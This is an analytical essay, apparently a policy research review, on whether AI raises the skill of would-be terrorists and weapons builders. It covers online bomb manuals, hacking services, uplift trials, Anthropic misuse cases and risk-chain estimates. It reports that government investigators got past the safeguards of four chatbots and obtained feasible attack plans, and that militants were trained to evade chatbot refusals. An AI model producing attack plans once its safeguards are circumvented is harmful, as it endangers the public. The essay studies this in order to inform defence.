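Mētis includes local knowledge as well as manual skill. Two veterans of the war in Bosnia, whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001, struggled to rent a flat in California, learn English and complete flying lessons. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years and spoke English. AI weakens this part of Kenney's argument more than the part about bombs. A chatbot can translate a lease and explain what a Californian landlord will ask, which is some of the local knowledge that Kenney thought people could gain only by living somewhere.

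Kenney also noticed that practice can expose a plotter, because building and testing bombs may attract the attention of neighbours or the police. Some training camps therefore let students fire their weapons only on the last day, which kept the camp secret but left the students without much skill. If AI reduced the number of attempts a person needed, it would also reduce this exposure, which could matter more to a plotter than the hours saved.

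*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed figures on the other side. It covers 223 people whom British courts convicted of terrorism, or who died carrying out an attack in Britain, from 1990 to 2014. Of these, 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended to do. About a third had used online resources to prepare for an attack, and one in ten had used them to get past a particular obstacle.

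Offenders' plans were related to whether they had learned online. Among those who plotted an attack, people who intended to use a homemade bomb had 3.3 times the odds of having learned online. People who chose a government target had 4.5 times the odds of those who chose civilians. As in the trials of AI, odds ratios make the difference look larger than it is. Of those who plotted against the government, 83% had learned online, which implies about 52% of those who plotted against civilians had. People who planned unarmed assaults were less likely to have learned online, presumably because they had little to look up.

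Gill and colleagues interpret this to mean that offenders went online for what their plans required. Their results weaken the idea that online material was useless to terrorists, at least for the technical part of a plot. They also found that people who had carried out lethal attacks were more likely to have learned online. But only 14% of the convictions, about 31 people, involved a completed attack of any kind, so this is weak evidence that the learning worked.

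The 2007 car bombers appear in both bodies of research. They had studied bomb-making online, and Gill and colleagues use them as an example of people who overcame an obstacle with the internet's help. The plotters found what they were looking for, but their bombs still didn't go off, which is the gap Kenney described.

The two accounts also agree that learning online rarely replaced contact with other people. Offenders who had learned online had 4.4 times the odds of having dealt face to face with others who shared their views, and people who had been to training camps were also more likely to have learned online. The paper is inconsistent about people who acted alone. In its detailed results, lone attackers had 2.6 times the odds of having learned online compared with members of a cell, but its summary lists belonging to a cell among the things that made online learning more likely. The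 detailed result makes more sense, because lone attackers have no colleagues to ask.

These data came mostly from news reports, and the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence of online learning. Journalists cover elaborate bomb plots in more detail than simple assaults, so some of the link between complicated attacks and online learning may reflect differences in news coverage.

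The most useful finding for the debate about AI is that from 2012 the share of offenders who learned online rose to 76%, but the number of offenders each year did not rise substantially. An earlier study by Gill and Corner of people who attacked alone similarly concluded that the internet had changed how they learned without increasing their number. The simplest explanation is that terrorists went online because everybody did. But perhaps there would have been fewer terrorists without the internet, or perhaps the police improved as fast as the plotters did.

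Kenney nevertheless underestimated how much written instructions could help a determined amateur. In 2013 two brothers killed three people and injured hundreds at the Boston Marathon with bombs that, according to Hammes, they had built from an article in al-Qaeda's online magazine. The Norwegian bomber Breivik had also taught himself from the internet. Video has since made the internet more useful for learning than the manuals Kenney examined, and novices in the biology trial rated YouTube above AI.

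### Hacking services and printed guns

A ready-made tool lets its user skip most of the learning. The script kiddies Schneier describes still had to run their programs themselves, but by the 2010s an unskilled attacker could pay for an attack. The website Webstresser rented out attacks that knock other websites offline by flooding them with traffic, for as little as €15 a month. When police shut Webstresser down in April 2018, Europol, the European Union's police agency, said the site had more than 136,000 registered users and had launched about four million attacks.

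That is about 29 attacks for each registered user, and hardly any of those customers could have built the service. People who warned about unskilled attackers were right about the numbers here but less right about the severity, because such an attack can cost a business money but usually ends when the flood of traffic stops. Webstresser also sold only this kind of attack, so a customer who wanted to break into a network and steal something had to learn how or find another supplier.

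Files for 3D-printed guns are only partly ready-made, because the downloader still needs a printer, ammunition and some patience, and has to put the gun together correctly. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published the design of a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in a few days before the US State Department had it taken off the group's website, and copies continued to circulate. Extremists later shared newer designs through encrypted services, as Cronin covers in her book.

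3D-printed guns have so far had much less effect than their publicity suggested, and they did not become a common weapon in mass killings in the decade after 2013. In 2019, a man carrying homemade guns, some with printed parts, tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, during a service. His guns jammed repeatedly and he could not get through the door, but he killed two people outside.

One reason is that many attackers had an easier option. Gill and Corner found that lone attackers outside the United States were more likely than American ones to learn online, and suggested that Americans could get firearms without searching for them. An attacker may not even need a gun. Broekaert and Clarke, who study how Islamic State adopts new technology, describe a man who rented an electric truck through an online service and drove it into a crowd in New Orleans. Such an attack takes almost no skill,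 so making other skills easier to learn adds little to the danger from someone content with that method.

### AI beside the earlier technologies

The table separates chatbots from agents because they differ most in who does the work. The entries for AI apply to models that answer the question, though a company's safeguards can prevent a model from answering.

| | Printed manual | Internet before AI | Ready-made tool | AI chatbot | AI agent |
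|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Price of a book | Almost nothing | Often low, such as €15 a month for Webstresser | Free or a monthly fee | Under $20 for all of RAND's hacking challenges |
| Search effort | Find the book, then the right page | High, with many unreliable sources | Low once the user knows what to get | Low | Low |
| Answers to the user's own problem | None | Only if a stranger replies | None | Yes, though some are wrong | It works on the problem itself |
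| Correction of errors | None | Slow and unreliable | None when the tool fails | Yes, if the user notices and describes the error | It can read error messages and try again |
| Doing the task itself | No | No | Yes, for one fixed task | Only if the task is to produce text or code | Many computer tasks, but physical work only through machines it can control |

A chatbot saves only a modest amount of money and search effort compared with the internet, which was already cheap and had good search engines. If money and search effort were all that mattered, the history of the *Cookbook* would be a fair guide to AI's effect, and AI would mostly change where plotters get their information.

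The larger change is in the next two rows. In August 1996 someone complained in an online discussion group that an explosive recipe posted there had nearly blown his arms off. Another member replied that if he hurt himself it was his own fault, and advised him not to cook at home next time. Before AI, people who had no expert to ask got this kind of help with troubleshooting. A chatbot without safeguards would try to find the mistake, which no manual could do, although the biology trials suggest that this help is less reliable than it sounds.

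AI also differs in how much its maker can see of its use. Jennifer Spindel, who also discussed Cronin's book, notes that Nobel collected no information about the groups that used dynamite, whereas some modern drones sent their location to the manufacturer on every flight. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly see how it is used. An open-weight model running on someone's own machine is more like dynamite, since its maker receives no such information, but copying it costs almost nothing and nobody has to live near a factory to get it.

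### Where the alarms came true

The technologies that were followed by clear increases in attacks gave people the means to attack. Dynamite supplied the explosive, Webstresser supplied ready-made attacks, and the Kalashnikov gave rebels a weapon that needed little maintenance or training. Manuals and websites supplied instructions and mostly changed how people already planning violence went about it. Published science did not give Aum Shinrikyo a working biological weapon, although the cult had members with the training to read it.

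This pattern supports the sceptics where chatbots only explain, but it also suggests that AI becomes more dangerous as it takes over the task. The pattern comes from only a handful of cases, though, and printed guns don't fit it well. Their files supply most of a weapon, yet no wave of killings followed. This may be because a printed gun was worse than the weapons attackers already had, while dynamite was much better than gunpowder.

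Dynamite also arrived when anarchists were looking for a way to fight governments. Cronin describes a combination of accessible weapons, fast news by telegraph and a movement that spread its ideas in newspapers and pamphlets. A cheap weapon leads to attacks only if people want to attack, which is a good reason not to predict the number of AI-assisted attacks from the models' abilities alone.

Early failures are not very reassuring, however. Valens Global's *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021), a study of how violent groups take up technology, describes a breakthrough stage at which a group's success rate improves significantly, which seems sudden to outsiders. Companies and governments then develop countermeasures, and it is uncertain which side will prevail. On this view, a decade in which printed guns jammed, or a year in which novices with chatbots failed in the laboratory, could as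 easily precede a breakthrough as show that none is coming.

### When the technology does the work

Every earlier technology left some of the work to its user. The reader of a manual had to adapt it to the materials at hand, and the buyer of dynamite had to make it into a bomb and get it to the target. Kenney's mētis is largely the skill of doing this work. An AI agent can do much of this work itself when the task is on a computer.

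An AI agent can also avoid the problem that kept Kenney's militants unskilled, which is that practising with explosives risks attracting the police. An attacker who wants to break into a common type of computer system can set up a copy at home and let an agent practise on it all night. The agent can fail many times without putting anyone at risk of arrest.

For physical attacks the old pattern should last longer. Even a perfect plan written by an agent is still a manual, and somebody has to obtain the materials and do the work, at the same risk of discovery as before. That person would have better instructions than readers of the *Cookbook* and could ask the agent for help when things went wrong, but would not have a ready-made tool equivalent to a stick of dynamite.

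Regulators also have fewer means of controlling AI than they had for dynamite in the nineteenth century. European governments could control dynamite because it was bulky and came from a limited number of factories, though they were slow to do so, partly because mines and railways wanted it. AI has similar defenders, with good reason. Avant's main objection to Cronin's call for regulation was that the features that make a technology useful to attackers also make it useful to everybody else. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, regulators have no equivalent of a factory to license. Governments can still control the physical materials an attack requires, and owners of computer systems can repair their systems.

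The older cases suggest what to look for in the next few years. If AI is like the early internet, the share of attackers who use it will climb quickly while the number of attackers stays about the same. If it is like dynamite or Webstresser, the number of attacks will rise too, and many of the new attackers will have no relevant training or practice. In either case, most people arrested for planning an attack will probably soon have used a chatbot, because most people will have. That alone will be very weak evidence that AI has created any new attackers.

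## Does the effect reach explosives, chemistry and missiles?

Proponents apply the learning-curve argument to many fields, but the large trials with people cover only biology and hacking. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial for explosives, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons or missiles, and researchers could hardly ask volunteers to attempt the real tasks. The evidence on these fields instead comes from tests of AI models, a US government test of chatbots, and a few criminal and military cases.

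### What makes a skill quicker to learn with AI

AI can help most when a learner's mistakes show up quickly, as they usually do in programming. Models also tend to be better at such skills because, as CSIS points out, developers train them heavily on work that is easy to check, such as coding.

In principle, AI can save the most time in fields where feedback is slow. The learner in the invented example at the start needed about 76 attempts to become competent, or 27 with an AI that raised the rate of learning. The AI saves seven weeks if each attempt takes a day, and about four years if each takes a month. But a learner who gets only one result a month has very little to show the AI, so its diagnoses are likely to be worse.

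Handwork limits the help more simply, since a chatbot can write a program but can't weld a joint.

Reducing the number of attempts a task takes helps more in a dangerous field than in a safe one. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of ending the project through injury or arrest, someone who needs 76 attempts has about a 22% chance of getting through them all, while someone who needs 27 has about a 58% chance. But bad advice also does more damage in a dangerous field, because a mistake may kill the learner before they can ask what went wrong.

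Finally, governments control some materials, and someone who knows how to use them still has to get them. AI can still help a buyer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find middlemen and write purchase requests that hid who the goods were for. Procurement was already this person's job, so Claude mostly saved clerical time.

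The table places the fields on these features in general terms, with hacking for comparison.

| Field | When an error shows | Handwork | Cost of a failure | Control of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Often within seconds | Almost none | Low on a practice machine | Little |
| Explosives | When the maker tests or uses the device | Moderate | Injury, death or police attention | Partial, since many ingredients have everyday uses |
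| Chemical weapons | Sometimes only when someone tests the product | High | Poisoning or discovery | Strict for the most dangerous chemicals |
| Nuclear weapons | After months or years for many steps | Very high, on an industrial scale | Enormous expense and possible discovery | Very strict |
| Missile software | Within seconds in a simulation, otherwise in flight | Low | Low until a test flight | Weak, since code is easy to copy |
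| Missile hardware | At a ground test or in flight | High | Explosion or discovery | Export controls on many parts |

On this reasoning, AI should speed up work on missile software the most and work on nuclear weapons the least. But the biology trial is a reason to be cautious about such predictions, because AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a slow task that takes hands-on practice.

AI may help some states with nuclear work, though CSIS stresses that it can't give an ordinary person enriched uranium or a precision factory. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower technical and tacit-knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. This applies the expert-first argument to governments, but the effect has not yet been demonstrated.

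### Missile software in simulation

There are at least some measurements for missile software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote code to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. A model got 12 launches per trial. After each one, it received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight and could then revise its code.

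Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked vehicle on 80% of its launches, the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 15% and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 on 5%. When the vehicle moved at road speed, the figures fell to 47%, 1.6% and zero. No model could reliably deal with camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to escape.

Opus 5 was also the only model to write its own small simulation of the drone, which gave it quick feedback on its code without using up one of its limited launches. This suggests that slow or expensive testing may protect a field less than the table implies if people understand the physics well enough to simulate it. Biology and much of chemistry are harder to simulate than a flying drone.

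Anthropic concedes that nothing replaces testing on real hardware, that materials and manufacturing remain constraints, and that it did not measure uplift directly. The models worked without internet access or a human partner, so a team using them might do better. As in the hacking re-test, the test involved no human learning. The results show how much of an engineer's work a model could take over, which matters very little to someone who doesn't already have a rocket, but a great deal to someone who does.

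### The government test of four chatbots

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators questioned the four most used AI platforms that spring: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned each platform to a scenario involving either a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

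All four platforms produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO then judged whether the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

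The investigators tried each platform only once. If each platform produced a usable plan only half the time, all four would still do so in about 6% of such tests, so the test is weak evidence of how reliably any one of them produces such plans. It does show that a persistent user could get them from the most popular products. The four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

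GAO says in its summary that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". The "weeks or months" figure is an estimate, because GAO had no comparison group that made plans using only the internet. The test therefore can't show how much time the chatbots saved.

GAO also built nothing, so it measured planning and not skill. This matters more for the bombings than for the attacks on the grid, because the grid plans relied on firearms or drones that an attacker could buy ready-made. Someone with a bombing plan would still have to build the bomb, and would have to judge whether the plan was sound without a bomb squad commander to ask.

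Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, has tested a wider range of models. Three in five failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The result is worrying for safeguards, but this test too measures what models answer, not what people can do with the answers.

### Two explosions in 2025

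On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, blew up a rented Tesla truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public, along with warnings.

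Livelsberger had many years of military experience, and a federal explosives official said the device was cruder than investigators would have expected from someone with his background. ChatGPT seems to have answered a few factual questions that a search engine could also have answered. He could probably have done much the same without it.

The second case is harder to judge. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a large car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed he had researched how to make powerful explosions. Bartkus had no known professional training, so the chatbot could have taught him something important.

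But prosecutors said he also had human help. They accused Daniel Park of sending him large quantities of a key ingredient and staying at his house for about two weeks, during which the two experimented in the garage. Park died in custody before a trial could test these claims. If they are true, Bartkus had materials, a partner and a chance to practise, which sceptics say a chatbot can't supply. The public summary of the chat records doesn't show whether the AI solved a problem that Park or an ordinary search could not.

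### Weapons engineers who used Claude

Anthropic's misuse report describes six cases involving conventional weapons. The most striking involves a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

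The group fired a guided rocket in a field test, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they deployed a working weapon. Its safeguards had blocked many but not all of their requests, and Anthropic then banned the accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so the ban could not undo everything the group had gained.

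In this case, Claude substituted for other ways of getting the programming done. Anthropic writes that in the weapons-development cases, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Without Claude, the Yemeni group would have needed to recruit programmers, work more slowly or use another AI model. Claude probably saved the group time, perhaps a lot, but the test failed, so no known weapon exists because of Claude's help.

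Anthropic's other three weapons-development cases resemble this one. The last column is a judgement from the details it published.

| Project | What Claude supplied | What the users already had | Probable difference without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone swarm, Russia | Much of the software, tested in simulation | A small specialist team with real circuit boards | Slower development |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software | Apparent links to a defence manufacturer | Slower paperwork and review |
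| Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, China | About 16 modules, over 12 versions | Apparent military research links and a privately run AI model | Some delay, or more use of the other model |

None of these users was a beginner, which fits the view that AI helps trained people first. But Anthropic was looking for weapons programmes, which mostly employ trained people, so the report can't show that beginners gain less.

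The cases closest to chemical weapons involve toxins. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Both already had the relevant skills. Anthropic's biological safeguards mostly did not block their work because they were designed to stop novices from making known weapons. A third researcher, who worked on bird flu, could use only Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

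Elgan (2026) goes well beyond what Anthropic reported. The headline, *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, presents the biological cases as weapons-making. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and that it is not asserting they intended harm. It calls the cases "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of state-linked research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Elgan also identifies the Yemeni group as the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic gives only the group's location.

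### Terrorist groups

The most detailed research on a terrorist group's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Her *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. According to The Decoder's summary of her findings, *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both factions of the group have set up AI units, and Islamic State has trained Boko Haram's commanders to get past chatbots' safeguards. Members use chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosive devices.

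Former members are well placed to describe what the group did with chatbots, but less able to say what its bombs would have been like without them, since Boko Haram had been building bombs and killing large numbers of people for more than a decade before chatbots became widely available. AI may have made an experienced group more effective, which would be serious, but the interviews are not evidence that it taught people to build bombs who couldn't do so before.

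In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). Indian investigators linked the attack to a network that included several doctors and had stockpiled nearly three tonnes of explosive material. People this educated and well supplied might well have managed with the internet alone. But medical training doesn't teach bomb-making, so the chatbot may have given them knowledge they lacked.

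Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to planning, propaganda and recruitment, but not to transform terrorism immediately. The known cases fit this expectation, but they could hardly rule out a larger change that has just begun.

### Would it have happened without AI?

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls AI's role "pivotal" because chatbots provided information that helped attackers. That explanation, which an AI system generated, doesn't establish that AI was pivotal, because a chatbot can give an attacker useful information without affecting whether the attack succeeds.

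A simple formula shows what "pivotal" would require. Let p₀ be the chance that a certain kind of person succeeds without AI and p₁ the chance that they succeed with it. If AI never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then among those who succeed with AI, the share who needed it is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If AI raises the chance of success from 30% to 40%, a quarter of the users who succeed would have failed without it. If AI doubles the chance, half of them would have. In the biology trial, 68.8% of novices with AI grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. Taking those figures at face value, about one in five of the successful AI users needed the AI.

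The formula requires p₀, which can't be estimated from a single case. For a special forces soldier who wants to make a crude device, p₀ is probably high, so AI is unlikely to have been decisive. For an untrained person working alone, p₀ could be close to zero, in which case almost every success with AI would be due to the AI. None of the cases described here clearly involves such a person.

A calculation based on success also misses changes in timing and scale. AI might make an attack deadlier or bring it forward by six months, giving the police less time to find the plotter. It might also persuade someone to try who otherwise wouldn't have.

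### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Known cases of people using AI to prepare attacks are a poor guide to the undiscovered ones. Suppose 100 people use AI this way, 80 of them careless and 20 careful. If investigators discover half of the careless people and a tenth of the careful ones, they will find 40 careless people and two careful ones. Careful people would then make up a fifth of the plotters but less than a twentieth of the known cases. If they are also better at using AI, the known cases will make AI look less useful to plotters than it is.

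Other biases exaggerate AI's role. Journalists are more likely to report an attacker's use of a chatbot than the use of a manual, and police may mention AI before they know whether it mattered. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, opens with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he might have used AI in the planning, but most details of the case remained secret. A case like this can easily end up on a list of AI-assisted plots even though almost nobody can say what the AI did.

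AI companies' reports add another bias. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. One platform in its report automatically sent biology questions to other companies' models when Claude was likely to refuse them, so Anthropic's own records can miss the most dangerous part of a user's work.

### Data that would help

Companies could report how many accounts they examined as well as the worst ones they found. Anthropic did this once, when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries. It found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Similar figures for explosives and chemistry, broken down by the users' apparent training, would show how much of the problem comes from beginners.

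Police already examine homemade bombs after attacks and arrests, and their records could help measure AI's effect without anyone's chat history. If AI is making amateurs more skilled, a growing share of their devices should work, and fewer makers should injure themselves. Investigators would still have to allow for other causes, such as better instructional videos.

In individual cases, investigators could ask specialists to review the suspect's conversations with the AI, mark each problem the suspect overcame, and judge whether an ordinary search would have solved it. Governments could share the results with researchers without publishing the technical details.

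Researchers could also run trials on harmless tasks that share the same features. Novices might build a model rocket that has to reach a set height, or make aspirin to a set purity, with or without AI. These tasks are much easier than making weapons, so the size of any effect would not carry over directly. But the trials would show whether AI helps less when a task involves more handwork and slower feedback, which is so far only a plausible guess.

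## How much more harm would follow if more people had the skill?

People who learn a dangerous skill still have to want to use it, keep going for months, get the materials, avoid the police and cause the damage they intended. In biology, Peppin and colleagues call knowledge "only one part of a biorisk chain". If five times as many people had the skill, harm could therefore increase fivefold or hardly at all.

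### The risk chain

In the usual model, expected harm per year is the number of people who try, times their chance of getting through each step, times the average harm when they succeed.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen. It rates the early steps, such as having the idea, as already easy, so AI can add little there. Raising the chance of success at a step from 90% to 100% multiplies the final result by only 1.1, while raising it from 2% to 10% multiplies it by five. The paper doesn't estimate the size of AI's effect because it found no data good enough to support an estimate.

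In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson used a chain like this to estimate who would be most likely to carry out an attack. They assumed that a few actors have a great deal of power, that most have very little, and that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

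To see why, suppose 1,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, one well-resourced team has a 90% chance, and everyone tries once. In the last column, AI makes the amateurs five times as likely to succeed at one step.

| Steps | Expected successes, amateurs | Expected successes, team | Total | Total after the fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
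| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 | 10.8 | 50.8 |

With six steps, the fivefold gain raises the total by less than 1%, because nearly all the danger comes from the team. With two steps, it raises the total almost fivefold. An AI agent that takes over several steps could therefore matter much more than a chatbot that improves one of them.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for a pathogen new to science this is finding out whether it would spread among people. He thinks only a large programme could do that, and that AI would not help because the data do not exist. If he is right, amateurs' chance at that step is close to zero, and five times almost nothing is still almost nothing. (He also describes Sandberg and Nelson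 as blaming amateurs for most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of what their abstract concludes.)

Montague estimates that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones, but he has no measurements to support the figure. His argument is also weaker for known diseases, although he points out that doctors would recognise one and might already have a vaccine.

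### When five times the skill means less than five times the harm

Risk rises in proportion to skill if everyone who might attack gains equally and the other steps in an attack don't change. This holds even if another step is difficult, because that step reduces the harm by the same factor before and after the gain. The rise is smaller if much of the existing risk comes from people who already have the skill. It is also smaller if the newly skilled people are worse at the other steps, which seems likely. People who master laboratory work without AI tend to be unusually able and determined, and that probably helps them with the other steps too.

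Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated each link in the chain for an individual or a group of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He made separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everybody else. The figures below are for the people with bachelor's degrees, without further help from AI.

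| Link | Best estimate | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom | Evidence, in his judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the degree and enough money | 20 million | 10–40 million | 4 | High |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 1% | 0.1–4% | 40 | Low |
| Would also get past screening, police and other practical obstacles | 26% | 10–70% | 7 | Medium |
| Would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.003–0.3 per million | 100 | Low |
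| The release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10–40% | 4 | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | 100 | High |

Righetti then imagined AI that let 11% instead of 1% of these graduates make the virus, and that also helped them plan. The number of people in all three groups who could carry out the work rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rose from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

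Part of that sevenfold rise came from Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try if success became easier. Without that assumption, multiplying his best estimates gives a rise of a little over fourfold. This is much less than elevenfold because, in his model, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the original risk, and AI only doubles their success in the laboratory.

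Six specialists reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians imply that the number of capable people would rise nearly fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, and that the annual risk would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than if they had worked independently.

If AI shortened the work, harm could also rise by more than the gain in skill, because fewer people would give up before finishing. Righetti estimated how long plotters persist from terrorist cases and forecasters' guesses, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Of those who put in one month, he thinks about 32% would last three months and 8% a year. This matches Klempner's rule that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. By these figures, if AI cut a year's work to three months, four times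 as many people would last long enough to finish. The estimate is very rough, though, and Righetti's range for the share who would last a year is 2% to 30%.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to forecast the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Thirty of the forecasters were "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry and colleagues report a median forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were about 7% without AI and 5% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

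The institute also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. A modest change seems right, because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

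The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.7% instead of 0.3%.

These figures imply how much of the risk depends on novices. Let f be the share of the baseline risk that rises in proportion to novices' success, and suppose the rest stays the same. If novices become k times as successful, the total risk is multiplied by

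1 + f(k − 1)

The forecasters' risk estimate rose by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, when k was 5. So f is (2.33 − 1)/(5 − 1), or about 0.33. On this reading, about a third of the baseline risk depends on novices' skill, and the other two-thirds comes from trained people, governments and accidents. The forecasters also gave a median risk of 1.3% for a trial in which half of the novices succeeded. With k at 10, that makes f about 0.37, close to the first estimate.

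The calculation attributes the whole predicted increase to novices, but an AI that helped them this much would probably help trained people too. If the forecasters allowed for that, trained people account for some of the increase, and the novices' share is smaller than a third. The institute counts laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and having more novices in laboratories might make accidents more common. The calculation also treats the medians as if they all came from one person. Rounding alone could put f anywhere from about a fifth to a half if each figure is accurate only to the nearest 0.1%.

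Even so, the formula implies that a doubling of novices' success, which the trial could not rule out, would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to about 0.4%. The forecasters did not expect a fivefold gain soon; their median forecast for the success rate of novices with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030.

An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4%, removing almost 90% of the added risk, with two safeguards in place: a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen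 customers and orders, and protection against tricking AI models into answering. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the second safeguard also required the leading models to be closed, meaning that nobody outside the company could download them.

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI merely matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, which is higher than their figure for a world where half of non-experts can make the virus. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Yet the median risk was still 0.3% in the institute's later survey, which began after o3's result. The two surveys questioned different groups, but people may also revise their estimates less than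 they say they will.

Forecasters have underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much the models would help novices in a laboratory. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats whether superforecasters can usefully estimate uplift at all as an open question. It adds that experts disagree so much that even their estimates are an uncertain standard for judging anyone else's. The surveys are better evidence of how informed people connect skill to harm than of how large the danger is.

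### Materials, refusals and open-weight models

Controls on materials can work even when AI has taught somebody everything they need to know. Experts in the 2025 survey thought only about 10% of science and engineering graduates could get the DNA for a particular dangerous virus, even without compulsory screening. Some put the figure far higher and cited private tests of the companies that sell DNA. When Righetti wrote in 2025, governments had issued screening guidelines, but companies were not legally required to follow them and their practices varied.

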